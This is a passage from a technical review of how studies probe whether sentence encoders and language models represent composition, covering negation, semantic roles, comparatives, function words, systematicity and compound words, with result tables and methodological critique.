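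Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed building whole datasets on this principle. They objected that a model could do well on SICK, a common test of composition at the time, without composing anything. Detecting a negation word was enough to find 86.4% of its contradictions, and 98.9% of the pairs made by adding a modifier were entailments. Their own example sentences also separate the agent from its verb. In "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", "the school" comes right before "recommended", but the professor did the recommending.

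Their first, much simpler trial used only active and passive sentences containing the word "school", and a linear classifier had to tell whether the school was the agent. The classifier was right 91% of the time with Skip-Thought vectors, and 48% and 49% of the time with two kinds of averaged word vectors. They pointed out that fairly simple rules about word order could produce the 91%.

### Sentences generated from events

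Two years later, Ettinger and colleagues built the full version with a program that generates sentences from event representations. Each representation records the verb, its agent and patient, the tense, whether the verb is active or passive, whether it is negated, and any relative clause attached to a noun. For "The student who is sleeping was not helped by the professor", the main event has "help" as its verb, the professor as agent and the student as patient, and is marked as past, passive and negated. The relative clause adds a second event, sleeping, attached to the student. Fixed rules turn each complete representation into exactly one sentence, so the right answer to any question about the event is known without annotation.

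A researcher specifies part of an event, for example that the professor is the agent of "help", and the program fills in the rest using the available nouns, verbs, tenses and structures. All the nouns refer to people, and every verb can take any of them, so a student helping a professor is as plausible as the reverse. No sentence has more than one relative clause.

The classifier receives a sentence vector and one or two query words, the readout that Adi and colleagues had used. Two of its tasks concern meaning:

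- Role: given a noun and a verb from the sentence, is the noun the agent of the verb?
- Negation: given one of the sentence's two verbs, is that verb negated?

Three more tasks concern the surface of the sentence: whether it contains a certain verb, whether it contains both a certain noun and a certain verb, and whether the noun comes before the verb. The order task matters for interpreting the role task, because order alone does not determine the agent:

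| Sentence | Is "professor" before "help"? | Is the professor the agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The professor helped the student. | yes | yes |
| The student was helped by the professor. | no | yes |
| The professor was helped by the student. | yes | no |
| The student helped the professor. | no | no |

On the role task, Ettinger and colleagues kept the noun-verb pairs in the test questions out of the training questions, so the classifier can't memorise that professors help. On the negation task, they put adverbs in front of both verbs, as in "not actually helping", so the classifier can't just look for "not" right beside the verb. They also kept some adverbs for the test, so it can't memorise the words in between.

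The other two safeguards check the data. If a bag-of-words model, which keeps no word order, beats chance on a task that requires order, the words alone must contain information about the answer. Ettinger and colleagues also replaced the sentence vectors with random vectors, and then did the same with the query words. Accuracy fell to chance each time, so neither input was enough by itself.

Each task had 4,000 training items and 1,000 test items, and all sentence vectors had 2,400 dimensions. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with chance at 50%. The denoising autoencoder, from Hill and colleagues, learns to rebuild a sentence from a corrupted copy.

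| Encoder | Role | Negation | Order | Two words | One word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bag of words | 51.3 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 63.7 | 99.0 | 92.9 | 79.8 | 100.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one-way | 62.3 | 96.6 | 93.2 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Skip-Thought, two-way | 63.2 | 74.7 | 88.7 | 79.4 | 96.6 |
| InferSent | 50.1 | 97.2 | 86.4 | 70.1 | 100.0 |

InferSent, which did best on many general benchmarks, scored exactly at chance on roles. The readout is probably not the cause, since the same classifier with the same kind of query reached 86.4% on order. The other three recurrent encoders scored 62% to 64% on roles, and even that may overstate how much role information they encode. The bag-of-words check detects cues in word choice but not in word order. If agents come before their verbs somewhat more often than patients do in the generated sentences, an encoder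 that captures only word order could score in the low sixties. Skip-Thought's drop from 91% in the 2016 trial also suggests that the earlier score was mostly due to the simplicity of the sentences, though the readout had changed too.

### Why the negation scores are so high

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the encoders linked "not" to the next verb. A network reading from left to right could do this by changing its state at "not", keeping that change while it reads any adverbs, and treating the first verb that follows as negated. In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", this correctly identifies "helping" as the negated verb.

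The rule of picking the next verb after "not" should work on practically all of their sentences, because relative clauses attach to nouns and only adverbs come between "not" and its verb. The rule still works when the test sentences contain new adverbs. It would fail on "Not one professor who was sleeping helped the student", where the next verb is "sleeping" but the negated verb is "helped". A score of 97% therefore shows that the vector records which verb came after "not". This is more than detecting a negation, but less than working out its scope, the part of the sentence it applies to.

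Two-way Skip-Thought did much worse, at 74.7%. Ettinger and colleagues offer two explanations: each direction has only 1,200 dimensions, and the backward network processes the verb before "not". But InferSent also combines a forward and a backward network in 2,400 dimensions, and it scored 97.2%. A difference between the two models, such as InferSent's max pooling or its training on natural language inference, more likely explains the gap.

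Finding the scope of a negation is still harder than spotting the negation word. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) gave language models ten solved examples, then asked for the scope of a negation in a new sentence. Qwen3-4B, a small model, copied out the right words 76.0% of the time. It scored 32.6% when it had to give only the last word of the scope, and 0% when it had to mark every token with a 0 or a 1. Simple heuristics scored 56% to 57%. Some of the errors surely come from the format, but a model that could reliably identify the scope should be able to name its last word.

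An encoder can also represent negation without affecting the similarity score. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) draws this conclusion about the text encoder of a vision-language model, where adding "not" shifts the vectors of different concepts in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between the shifts. Ordinary text encoders have the same weakness. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), most failed even a simple example in which negation should have lowered the similarity. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to fix this by training encoders further on contrasting sentences written by a language model.

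Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, found almost the opposite pattern when she examined which words BERT predicts in a context. BERT was partly sensitive to role reversal but clearly insensitive to negation. Later studies, such as *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), test how large language models handle roles.

### Comparisons that reuse the same words

A probe is a new classifier, so its score leaves open how a finished inference system treats word order. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, tested InferSent together with the classifier it had learned on SNLI. Their Comparisons dataset has three types of pairs, 14,670 of each. For the text "X is more Y than Z", such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man", the hypotheses are:

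| Type | Contradicted | Entailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | Z is more Y than X | X is more Y than Z |
| More-less | X is less Y than Z | Z is less Y than X |
| Not | X is not more Y than Z | Z is not more Y than X |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words. A bag-of-words model must give them the same answer, so it can get at most one of the two right, and its accuracy can't exceed 50%. Its accuracy can be lower, because "neutral" is also a possible answer and is wrong for both. The vocabulary follows SNLI's closely, so unfamiliar words can't explain a failure.

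| Type | Bag of words | InferSent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| More-less | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Not | 49.0 | 45.2 |

On SNLI's test set, the same InferSent network scored 84.8% and the bag-of-words model 54.0%. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that such a gap does not prove that an encoder represents how words combine, as researchers often assumed. In the more-less row, for example, InferSent beats the bag-of-words model by 20 points but does no better than a model without word order could. Averaging loses some information about the words as well as their order, so an encoder can score higher by keeping more information about the words. A bag-of-words model is useful for checking that a dataset has no giveaway words, but beating it is only weak evidence that an encoder represents how words combine.

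InferSent's errors were not random. It called nearly all the same-type pairs entailments and nearly all the more-less pairs contradictions, and it leaned towards contradiction on the not-type pairs. Dasgupta and colleagues proposed three habits that would produce these answers, and looked in SNLI for patterns that could have taught them:

- **Word overlap.** Contradictions make up a third of SNLI, but only 24.8% of the 10,000 pairs with the highest lexical overlap and 8.5% of the top 1,000. A network that learns from these pairs has reason to avoid "contradiction" when two sentences share all their words.
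- **Antonyms.** When one sentence contains an antonym of a word in the other, 61.2% of the pairs are contradictions and 18.0% are entailments. "More" and "less" are such a pair.
- **Negation.** Among pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't", 58.4% are contradictions and 20.0% are entailments. Such pairs are rare, though, and include only 3.3% of all contradictions.

The evidence for the antonym habit is weaker in the high-overlap pairs, which resemble the Comparisons most. Of the 10,000 pairs with the most overlap, 24.8% are contradictions and 39.5% are entailments. Antonyms appear in 43.5% of those contradictions and 8.7% of those entailments, or about 1,080 and 340 pairs. But the paper also reports that 28.9% of high-overlap pairs with antonyms are contradictions and 34.3% are entailments. These figures cannot all be right, so it is unclear whether the habit would have helped on such pairs.

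InferSent was slightly sensitive to word order, but in a way that lowered its score. On not-type pairs, it predicted "entailment" more often for the contradictions, which keep the text's order of X and Z, than for the entailments, which reverse it. If InferSent tends to treat a changed order as evidence against entailment, that would explain both this pattern and a score below 50%.

These tendencies are consistent with InferSent's score of 50.1% on the role task. Word choice is usually enough to determine the label in SNLI, so training on it did little to make the encoder represent roles.

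### Composition or a learned template?

InferSent's network can learn the comparison rules when trained on examples that require them. Dasgupta and colleagues first trained the existing network further on 40,000 pairs from the Comparisons dataset. It reached 99.8% on 2,000 new comparisons but fell from 84.8% to 56.4% on SNLI. They then trained a new network from scratch on a mix of SNLI and the 40,000 pairs. It scored 85.0% on SNLI and about 100% on the comparisons (99.55% in the paper's text, 100% in its table). They concluded that the original failure came from the training data, not the network's design.

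That conclusion is sound, but the near-perfect score is weaker evidence of composition. The test pairs combine X, Y and Z in new ways but use the same few sentence frames as the training pairs. A network can get them all right by checking only whether X and Z are in the same order in both sentences, and whether the hypothesis swaps "more" and "less" or adds "not". If the hypothesis makes neither change, the same order means entailment; if it makes either one, the reversed order means entailment. A bag-of-words model can't apply this rule, but a network could apply it without being able to work out what follows from "X is as cheerful as Z".

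Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, tested how far the learned rule extends. They gave the retrained network comparisons with new material in place of X and Z:

| What stands for X and Z | Trained on SNLI only | Retrained with comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nouns absent from the training data | 47.9 | 82.0 |
| Random vectors in place of word vectors | 48.0 | 83.2 |
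| Long phrases, such as "the grumpy man in front of us" | – | 84.9 |
| Familiar adjectives, which make the sentence ungrammatical | 47.9 | 49.3 |

The network could apply the rule to a "word" that was pure noise, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of noun pairs. Its failure on adjectives matters little, because "The punctual is more cheerful than the man" has no clear meaning for people either.

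Another experiment gave a stranger result. Dasgupta and colleagues divided long noun phrases into two groups. Phrases in one group appeared in both same-type and more-less pairs during training. What they varied was the training on the other group, and they then tested it on both types:

| Training on the second group of phrases | Tested in more-less pairs | Tested in same-type pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
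| None | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Only in more-less pairs | 99.7 | 67.7 |
| Only in same-type pairs | 61.2 | 100.0 |

The network did much worse on phrases it had seen in the other type of pair than on phrases it had never seen, probably because the two types need opposite rules. Keeping the order means entailment in same-type pairs, while reversing it means entailment in more-less pairs. If a phrase occurs with only one rule in training, the network can use the phrase to decide which rule to apply. Dasgupta and colleagues compare this to belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, but note that people can overcome the bias with time and effort.

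This is the best evidence that the network had not fully learned to compose, because the contribution of "more" or "less" should not depend on which man is grumpy. This dependence also limits how much extra training data can help. Most words in ordinary text occur in only a fraction of their possible contexts, and covering every combination would take an impossible number of examples.

Comparative sentences can still expose biases in language models, though the bias may now come from the prompt. *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model Swallow scored 61.9% when the prompt listed the labels in the order entailment, contradiction, neutral, but 22.5% when the first two were swapped. GPT-4o gave more balanced answers.

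### Function words in ordinary sentences

Function words, such as "more", "less" and "not", are a small, closed class of words that mainly show how the rest of a sentence fits together. In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019) tested nine kinds of function words, using sentences from existing texts instead of generated ones. They changed a word or two in each sentence by rule and had three people judge the result, which gave 3,544 items.

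Four of the tasks are to judge whether a sentence sounds natural. "Rooms very clean but smelled very fresh" does not, because "but" needs a contrast. The other three replace question words such as "who" and "where", swap "the" and "a", or move the boundary between two unpunctuated sentences. The remaining five are inference tasks that change a preposition or add negation. For example, "This is a common problem" entails "This is not an uncommon issue we are facing", but "This is not a common problem" does not.

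Kim and colleagues wanted to know which training task teaches an encoder the most about such words, so they trained a two-layer bidirectional LSTM separately on each of seven tasks and then froze it. The table shows accuracies in per cent for three of these encoders. Grammar tagging means predicting, for each word, a tag that describes how it combines with its neighbours. BERT was not frozen. The last column shows the accuracy of individual annotators.

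| Task | Items | Majority | Untrained LSTM | Grammar tagging | Inference | Language modelling | BERT | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question words | 584 | 50 | 51 | 63 | 55 | 67 | 50 | 86 |
| "The" or "a" | 508 | 50 | 59 | 66 | 61 | 72 | 52 | 86 |
| "And", "but", "or" | 456 | 50 | 53 | 61 | 68 | 63 | 97 | 88 |
| Sentence boundary | 478 | 50 | 51 | 82 | 62 | 71 | 90 | 82 |
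| Prepositions | 358 | 37 | 46 | 45 | 50 | 45 | 52 | 77 |
| Negation | 591 | 40 | 55 | 50 | 59 | 53 | 65 | 80 |
| Spatial words | 157 | 46 | 54 | 45 | 62 | 54 | 76 | 86 |
| Quantifiers | 323 | 48 | 62 | 58 | 65 | 60 | 78 | 87 |
| Comparatives | 89 | 49 | 48 | 48 | 53 | 55 | 74 | 85 |

Language modelling had the best average of the seven training tasks, at 62%, but no task was best throughout. Training on inference helped most with negation, and specifically with "not". On items with an explicit "not", the inference encoder scored 53% and the untrained one 43%, while on items that replace a word with its antonym both scored 65%. Training encoders to match captions to images, or to predict the next sentence, lowered their score on spatial words to 40%, 14 points below the untrained network.

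Only the four naturalness tasks test sentence vectors. For these, a small classifier took max-pooled vectors as input. For the inference tasks, the readout was trained on Multi-NLI and used attention to compare every word of one sentence with every word of the other. With this readout, the untrained encoder reached 73.8% on Multi-NLI, against 75.6% for the encoder trained on Multi-NLI, so the readout must account for most of the accuracy.

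Several of the differences are also too small to interpret. With 89 comparatives, chance alone moves a score by about five points, which covers the whole range from 48% to 55%. BERT's results on question words and articles are odd too, because a model that gets 97% on conjunctions is unlikely to lack all information about "who" and "where". BERT had only about 400 examples to adapt to each naturalness task. If that training failed and BERT gave the same answer every time, it would score 50% on a balanced set. In that case, the low scores are weak evidence about what BERT had learned before.

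### Do function words keep their meaning with new nouns?

If someone understands "John loves the girl", they also understand "The girl loves John". Philosophers and linguists call this systematicity. It follows from composition if each word contributes the same meaning wherever it occurs. English speakers who don't know what a blicket is can therefore still see that "All blickets wug" and "Some blickets don't wug" contradict each other.

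Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, built an artificial language to test this in encoders. Each sentence has slots for a quantifier, an optional adjective, a noun, an optional clause, an optional negation and a verb, as in "All brown dogs that bark don't run". The nouns and verbs come in blocks of six each. Within a block, they form a chain from specific to general, such as dogs, mammals, animals, and the network never sees words from different blocks in the same sentence pair. The quantifiers, modifiers and negation appear in every block with the same meaning. A logical system computes which of seven relations holds between two sentences, for instance that one entails the other or that exactly one of them must be true.

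Goodwin and colleagues trained four encoders, each with a classifier that took the two sentence vectors as input. They used training sets of 20 blocks (51,743 pairs) or 185 blocks (478,649 pairs). On new pairs made of familiar words, all four scored between 93% and 96%. They then tested the networks on 20 blocks of new nouns and verbs, which had random vectors from the same distribution as the starting vectors of the familiar words.

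In one test, both sentences contain the same new noun and verb, so the function words alone determine the answer. In another, the researchers swapped the order of the sentences in new-word pairs that a network had classified correctly. The table shows accuracy on pairs in which exactly one sentence must be true. This relation is the hardest for most of the encoders, and swapping the sentences does not change the right answer.

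| Encoder | Same new words, 20 blocks | Same new words, 185 blocks | Reversed, 20 blocks | Reversed, 185 blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-way GRU | 55.7 | 84.2 | 63.0 | 70.5 |
| Convolutional network | 73.3 | 73.7 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| LSTM with attention | 23.7 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 84.3 |
| InferSent's LSTM | 90.7 | 85.5 | 57.2 | 65.6 |

Scores on most other relations were much higher, often above 90%, so the networks had learned a good deal about the function words. But their success depended on which random vectors stood for the nouns and verbs. On reversed pairs of this kind, accuracy varied between blocks, which differ only in those vectors, with a standard deviation of 31 to 38 points after training on the smaller set and 24 to 35 points after training on the larger one. The larger set, which had nine times as much data, improved most of the scores, but InferSent's score on identical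 words fell.

The classifier's inputs help explain the trouble with reversal. It receives the two sentence vectors, their product and their signed difference. Reversing the sentences swaps the vectors and flips the sign of the difference, so the design doesn't guarantee the same answer in both orders, and the network has to learn from examples that the answers should match.

In a third test, Goodwin and colleagues took a pair of sentences with new words, which a network had classified correctly, and changed one function word, for instance "all" to "some". They argue that the correct first answer shows that the network had assigned suitable meanings to the new words, so any later error must come from the function word. This does not quite follow when the two sentences contain different new words. A random vector contains no information about whether blickets are a kind of something else, so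 the first answer may have been a lucky guess. The test with identical words avoids this problem and is the stronger evidence.

Much larger models still struggle with nonsense words, although the best-known example is a harder test. *DecompSR* (2025) tested GPT-4o and o4-mini on questions about spatial layouts, both in English and in a nonsense version. The models were first given five examples that paired nonsense stories with English ones but gave no direct translations. On questions needing one step of reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 37% in the nonsense version, and o4-mini's fell from 99% to 51%. The models had to work out the meaning of the nonsense words from the examples, whereas Goodwin and colleagues' networks already had every function word they needed. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

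Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that even a network that passed all these tests would not settle the debate that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn began in 1988, because the challenge was to explain systematicity, not just to produce it. A list can perfectly handle a language with only four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb), but it doesn't explain why a speaker who has aRb must also have bRa. A system that builds sentences from a, b and R does explain this.

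A weaker demand is that a sentence vector contain separate parts for words and roles. Zhang and McCoy tested this by trying to rebuild recent encoders' vectors for sentences such as "the artist will … the engineer" from vectors for each word and each role. They fitted these vectors without any sentences that had seven of the nouns as subjects or seven others as objects. The rebuilt vectors accounted for 95% of the variation among sentences with these unseen pairings, compared with 97% for familiar ones. The encoders' vectors are therefore close to a regular combination of parts, at least for this sentence frame. But the 95% alone doesn't show how strongly they represent roles, because a vector that depended almost entirely on which words occur would also be easy to rebuild.

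Goodale and Mascarenhas also dispute that networks already behave systematically. They re-examined a model that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Lake and Baroni had trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as repeating a disc three times. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the model had trouble with operations only slightly different from those in its training, and that it made unsystematic errors even on many problems of the kind it had trained on.

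## Composition in transformers and large language models

Researchers studying composition in transformers ask whether a sentence's vector encodes who did what to whom, and whether they can predict that vector from the vectors of the sentence's parts. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. For example, a bag-of-words average is perfectly predictable from the vectors of its parts but does not encode roles.

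### Reversals, passives and shared words

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning and colleagues studied roles in four models. BERT and GPT-2 Small have a little over 100 million parameters each, while Llama 2 and Persimmon have 7 and 8 billion. All four are now old or small, and the newest two date from 2023. The researchers left out models further trained on human feedback because they wanted to know what models learn from word prediction alone.

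They wrote 94 base sentences in which either person could plausibly have acted on the other, and made four variants of each. They represented each sentence by the vector of the marker that BERT puts before every sentence or, in the other models, by the vector of the full stop. Averaging all the token vectors gave similar results. They computed the cosine between each base sentence and its variants. For comparison, 117 people rated the similarity of such pairs from 1 to 100.

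The table shows the variants of "The lawyer saved the author". The word overlap, which is not from the paper, is the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

| Variant | Roles | Word overlap | Rank by cosine, all four models | People's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The author saved the lawyer. | reversed | 1.00 | 1 (closest) | lower |
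| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same | 0.67 | 2 | higher |
| The attorney rescued the writer. | same | 0.14 | 3 | higher |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | reversed | 0.11 | 4 | lower |

In all four models, the sentence with reversed roles was closer to the base sentence than the passive with the same meaning. With 95% confidence, this holds for 95% to 100% of such sentences in BERT and for 77% to 91% in Llama 2. People, by contrast, rated the two variants with the same roles about equally high and the two with reversed roles about equally low, whatever the wording.

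Denning and colleagues conclude that syntax influences the vectors more strongly than roles do. But word overlap alone gives the same full ranking as the models. The reversed sentence has exactly the words of the base sentence, while the passive adds "was" and "by". A bag-of-words model would therefore also place the reversal closer to the base sentence than the passive. The researchers mention that overlap may explain why the sentences with synonyms ranked so low, but it could also explain their main result.

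*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) shows that unequal word overlap can make comparisons misleading for embedding models. It compares reversals of a decision, such as adding a negation or changing a quantity, with faithful restatements in other words. The reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and the restatements about 0.06. With this difference in overlap, the reversal moved the vector less than the restatement in all 180 cases. When the overlap was matched, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. These were not role reversals, so the result doesn't overturn the finding on lawyers and authors.

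### Twelve ways to give someone milk

The second experiment by Denning and colleagues controls for word overlap much better. They wrote 50 sets of 24 sentences, 1,200 in all. Each set uses twelve grammatical structures, once with each of two people as the giver. The structures vary in whether they are active or passive, whether they follow the pattern of "gave the woman the milk" or "gave the milk to the woman", and whether they begin with "It was". A sentence in one structure can be compared with two sentences in another that contain the same words as each other, one with the same giver as the first sentence and one with the other giver.

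The models still showed little sign of encoding roles. When two sentences differed in one of the three respects, same-role pairs were closer than opposite-role pairs in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, but not in BERT. When they differed in two or three respects, same-role pairs were not closer in any model, and opposite-role pairs were closer in GPT-2. People rated the same-role pairs as more similar in all these cases.

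Even the partial success may be due to word order. For example, "The man gave the woman the milk" has the same roles as the version that begins "It was the man who", but both also mention the man before the woman. Most pairs with one difference keep the order in this way unless one sentence is passive.

A cosine weighs all the entries of a vector equally, so it could miss roles stored in only a few of them. The researchers therefore trained a linear classifier on each layer to tell same-role from opposite-role pairs, using the difference between the two sentences' vectors as input. They trained it on ten of the structures and tested it on pairs from the other two, repeating this for all 66 splits. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, where chance is 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, had a mean accuracy with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending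 on which structures were held out, and was at or below chance on nearly 35% of the splits.

### Could the classifier have found the roles?

As in the earlier example of the chasing mouse, no single threshold on subtracted vectors can separate pairs that agree on a role from pairs that disagree. The test pairs also form crossed sets of four, on which a linear classifier that always subtracts the two structures in the same order cannot exceed 75% accuracy. A low score would then result from the readout and be weak evidence about the vectors.

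But 99.5% on one split is far above that limit, so the procedure must have differed from plain subtraction in a fixed order. Perhaps the researchers took absolute differences, or perhaps the order depended on the giver. If the sentence with the man as giver always came first in opposite-role pairs, those pairs would always differ in the same direction, which a linear classifier could detect. The paper describes neither step, so it is unclear how well the classifier could have found a linearly stored role, or how much its low average counts against the models.

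Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the models might store roles non-linearly, but reply that roles would then be an exception, because earlier work found many other concepts, such as sentiment and truthfulness, in linear form. This reply misses the problem with subtraction, because whether two sentences agree can remain non-linear even when each vector stores its own roles linearly. Testing whether a given noun is the agent of a single sentence, as Ettinger and colleagues did, would be more informative. Another option is to prompt the model with yes-or-no questions such as "Did the surgeon email the professor?", as *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) does. Denning and colleagues decided against prompting because a model could fail by misunderstanding the question.

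### Roles in attention

They had more success with BERT's attention heads. Each of BERT's 144 heads sets how much information each token takes from every other token. For each head, they took the ten attention weights that connect the verb, the two people and the milk (excluding those between the verb and the milk), and trained the same kind of classifier on the weights of two sentences side by side.

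The best head reached 79%, and its accuracy hardly changed with the number of grammatical differences between the sentences. In this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the receiver in most structures. The test covered only BERT, because tokens in the other three models cannot attend to later words.

A simple trick identifies the giver in eleven of the twelve structures, even though they were meant to rule out such tricks. The giver is the first person mentioned, or the second if the sentence contains "by". The only exception is "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". This rule would classify the pairs correctly in 55 of the 66 splits, for an overall accuracy of 83%. The head may still track the giver in a more general way, but its score of 79% does not show this. The researchers also did not test whether BERT uses the head's information when it predicts words.

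They also compare the classifiers with people, 70.3% of whom rated same-role pairs as more similar than opposite-role ones. This comparison is loose because the participants gave general similarity ratings without training, while each classifier was trained on 9,000 pairs labelled for exactly this distinction.

### Adding up the concepts in a sentence

The usual way to test whether vectors can be predicted from their parts is to assume that the parts add up and measure the prediction error. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants, each labeled with three or four of 47 concepts. For example, "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" has the labels location, theater name and genre.

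They put the labels in a matrix A, with a row for each sentence, a column for each concept, and a 1 wherever the sentence has the concept. The sentence vectors form the rows of a second matrix, U. Canonical correlation analysis looks for weights that make the two matrices agree as closely as possible:

ρ = max corr(A W_A, U W_U)

Here W_A weights the concepts and W_U weights the entries of the vectors. With enough weights, some correlation will appear even in meaningless data. Guo and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels among the sentences 100 times and repeated the analysis. For the two encoders they tested this way, the real labels gave significantly higher correlations than the shuffled ones.

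A correlation does not show that the parts can predict a new whole. For that, they averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which left 90 combinations. They then removed one combination i and found a vector for each concept, the rows of X, from the rest:

A₋ᵢ X = U₋ᵢ

The prediction for the missing combination, ûᵢ = aᵢ X, is the sum of the vectors of its concepts. The table shows the average cosine between the predicted and real vectors, and how often the real vector was among the five closest to the prediction.

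| Encoder | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled labels | Among the closest five | Same, shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBERT (a small sentence encoder) | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B, averaged tokens | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

The predictions are clearly better than chance, so the vectors have additive structure. Llama 2 has the highest cosine, 0.94, but not the best result, because its vectors are so similar that shuffled labels give 0.82.

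This structure has little to do with how words combine. The labels record only which topics a sentence mentions, and a bag-of-words model captures those too. Averaging all sentences with the same labels also removes most of what distinguishes them, including their grammar.

Results from BERT at different stages of training support this reading. An untrained BERT already placed the right vector among the closest five 44% of the time. The figure rose to 55% after 20,000 steps and was back at 44% after a million. Guo and colleagues conclude, mainly from the cosine and the prediction error, that additive structure increases with training. But the cosine advantage of real over shuffled labels peaked at 13.8% after 20,000 steps and had fallen to 4.9% after two million. A network with random weights still mixes the vectors of its input words, and this seems to be enough to produce much of the effect.

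Their results by layer also depend on the baseline. In SBERT, the cosine rises to 0.94 in the fifth layer and drops to 0.78 in the last, which they describe as a decline in compositionality. But with shuffled labels it drops further, from 0.83 to 0.49. The advantage of the real labels therefore grows from 0.11 in the fifth layer to 0.29 in the last, where the vectors are further apart.

### Compound words, real and invented

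In *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025) studied 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "toothache". They tested six formulas for predicting a compound's vector, w, from the vectors of its two parts, u and v. They ran the tests on BERT and on commercial encoders from Google, Mistral and OpenAI. The table gives the average cosine between the predicted and real vectors.

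| Formula | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum: u + v | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Weighted sum: αu + βv | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Entry-by-entry product: u ∘ v | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.61 |
| Dilation: (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Ridge regression on u and v side by side | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Small neural network | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

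Dilation stretches one vector in the direction of the other, and ridge regression fits a linear model while penalising large weights. Adding the two vectors works nearly as well as most of the other formulas, and the best formula is also linear.

BERT has the highest cosines, but Nagar and colleagues judge it the least compositional. They compared each set of cosines with those between random pairs of compounds, using a measure of how little two distributions overlap. BERT's sums scored 0.29, against 0.82 to 0.83 for the other encoders, because any two BERT vectors are similar. The measure does not help much in ranking the better formulas, because every formula except the product scored between 0.82 and 0.83 on the three commercial encoders, which suggests that the distributions hardly overlapped.

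They then recombined parts of real compounds into 10,000 new ones, such as "zoodough" and "widowrise". For Mistral's encoder, the sum predicted the new compounds slightly better than it predicted the real ones, with a cosine of 0.862 against 0.854. The researchers infer that compositionality comes from the encoder's architecture and not from its training. This does not follow, because although the encoder had never seen "zoodough", it had learned from enormous amounts of text how to handle "zoo", "dough" and word combinations in general. The right comparison would be an untrained encoder with the same architecture.

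The near-equality of the two cosines may also point to a weakness in the vectors. The real compounds include "hotdog", "hamstring" and "dumbbell", whose meanings have little to do with their parts, while an invented compound has no meaning beyond its parts. If the vectors fully reflected word meaning, the sum should fit the real compounds noticeably worse. Averaging over thousands of words, most of them fairly transparent, may hide this effect, but the vectors may also depend heavily on the letters or tokens in the compound.

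A sum also gives the same prediction for "houseboat" and "boathouse", since u + v equals v + u. A weighted sum can distinguish them, but tuning the weights raised the cosine by at most 0.002. The success of addition therefore does not show whether the vectors contain information about the order of the parts.

### Phrases with the same words

Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, had tested this five years earlier with models of the BERT generation: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa. They started from 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, have a rating of 0.724. They then selected the 410 pairs in which both phrases consist of the same two words:

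| Phrase | Reversed | Human rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| adult female | female adult | 0.812 |
| arms control | control arms | 0.473 |
| law school | school law | 0.382 |

Word overlap is the same for all reversed pairs, so it can't help to predict their ratings. Cosines between averaged token vectors correlated strongly with the ratings on the full set, but the correlations fell sharply on the reversed pairs, often to about zero. Two-word phrases are unusual input for these models, so Yu and Ettinger also placed them in sentences from Wikipedia. This raised the correlations, but no model reached 0.3.

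The researchers also trained a classifier with a hidden layer, which can compare two vectors, to recognise paraphrases. It did very well on ordinary pairs, but its accuracy fell to just above the 50% expected by chance when every pair, paraphrase or not, shared exactly half its words. For example, "communication infrastructure" is a paraphrase of "telecommunications infrastructure" but not of "data infrastructure". With sentence context, accuracy on such pairs was about 60% at best. The poor results were therefore not due to the use of cosine similarity.

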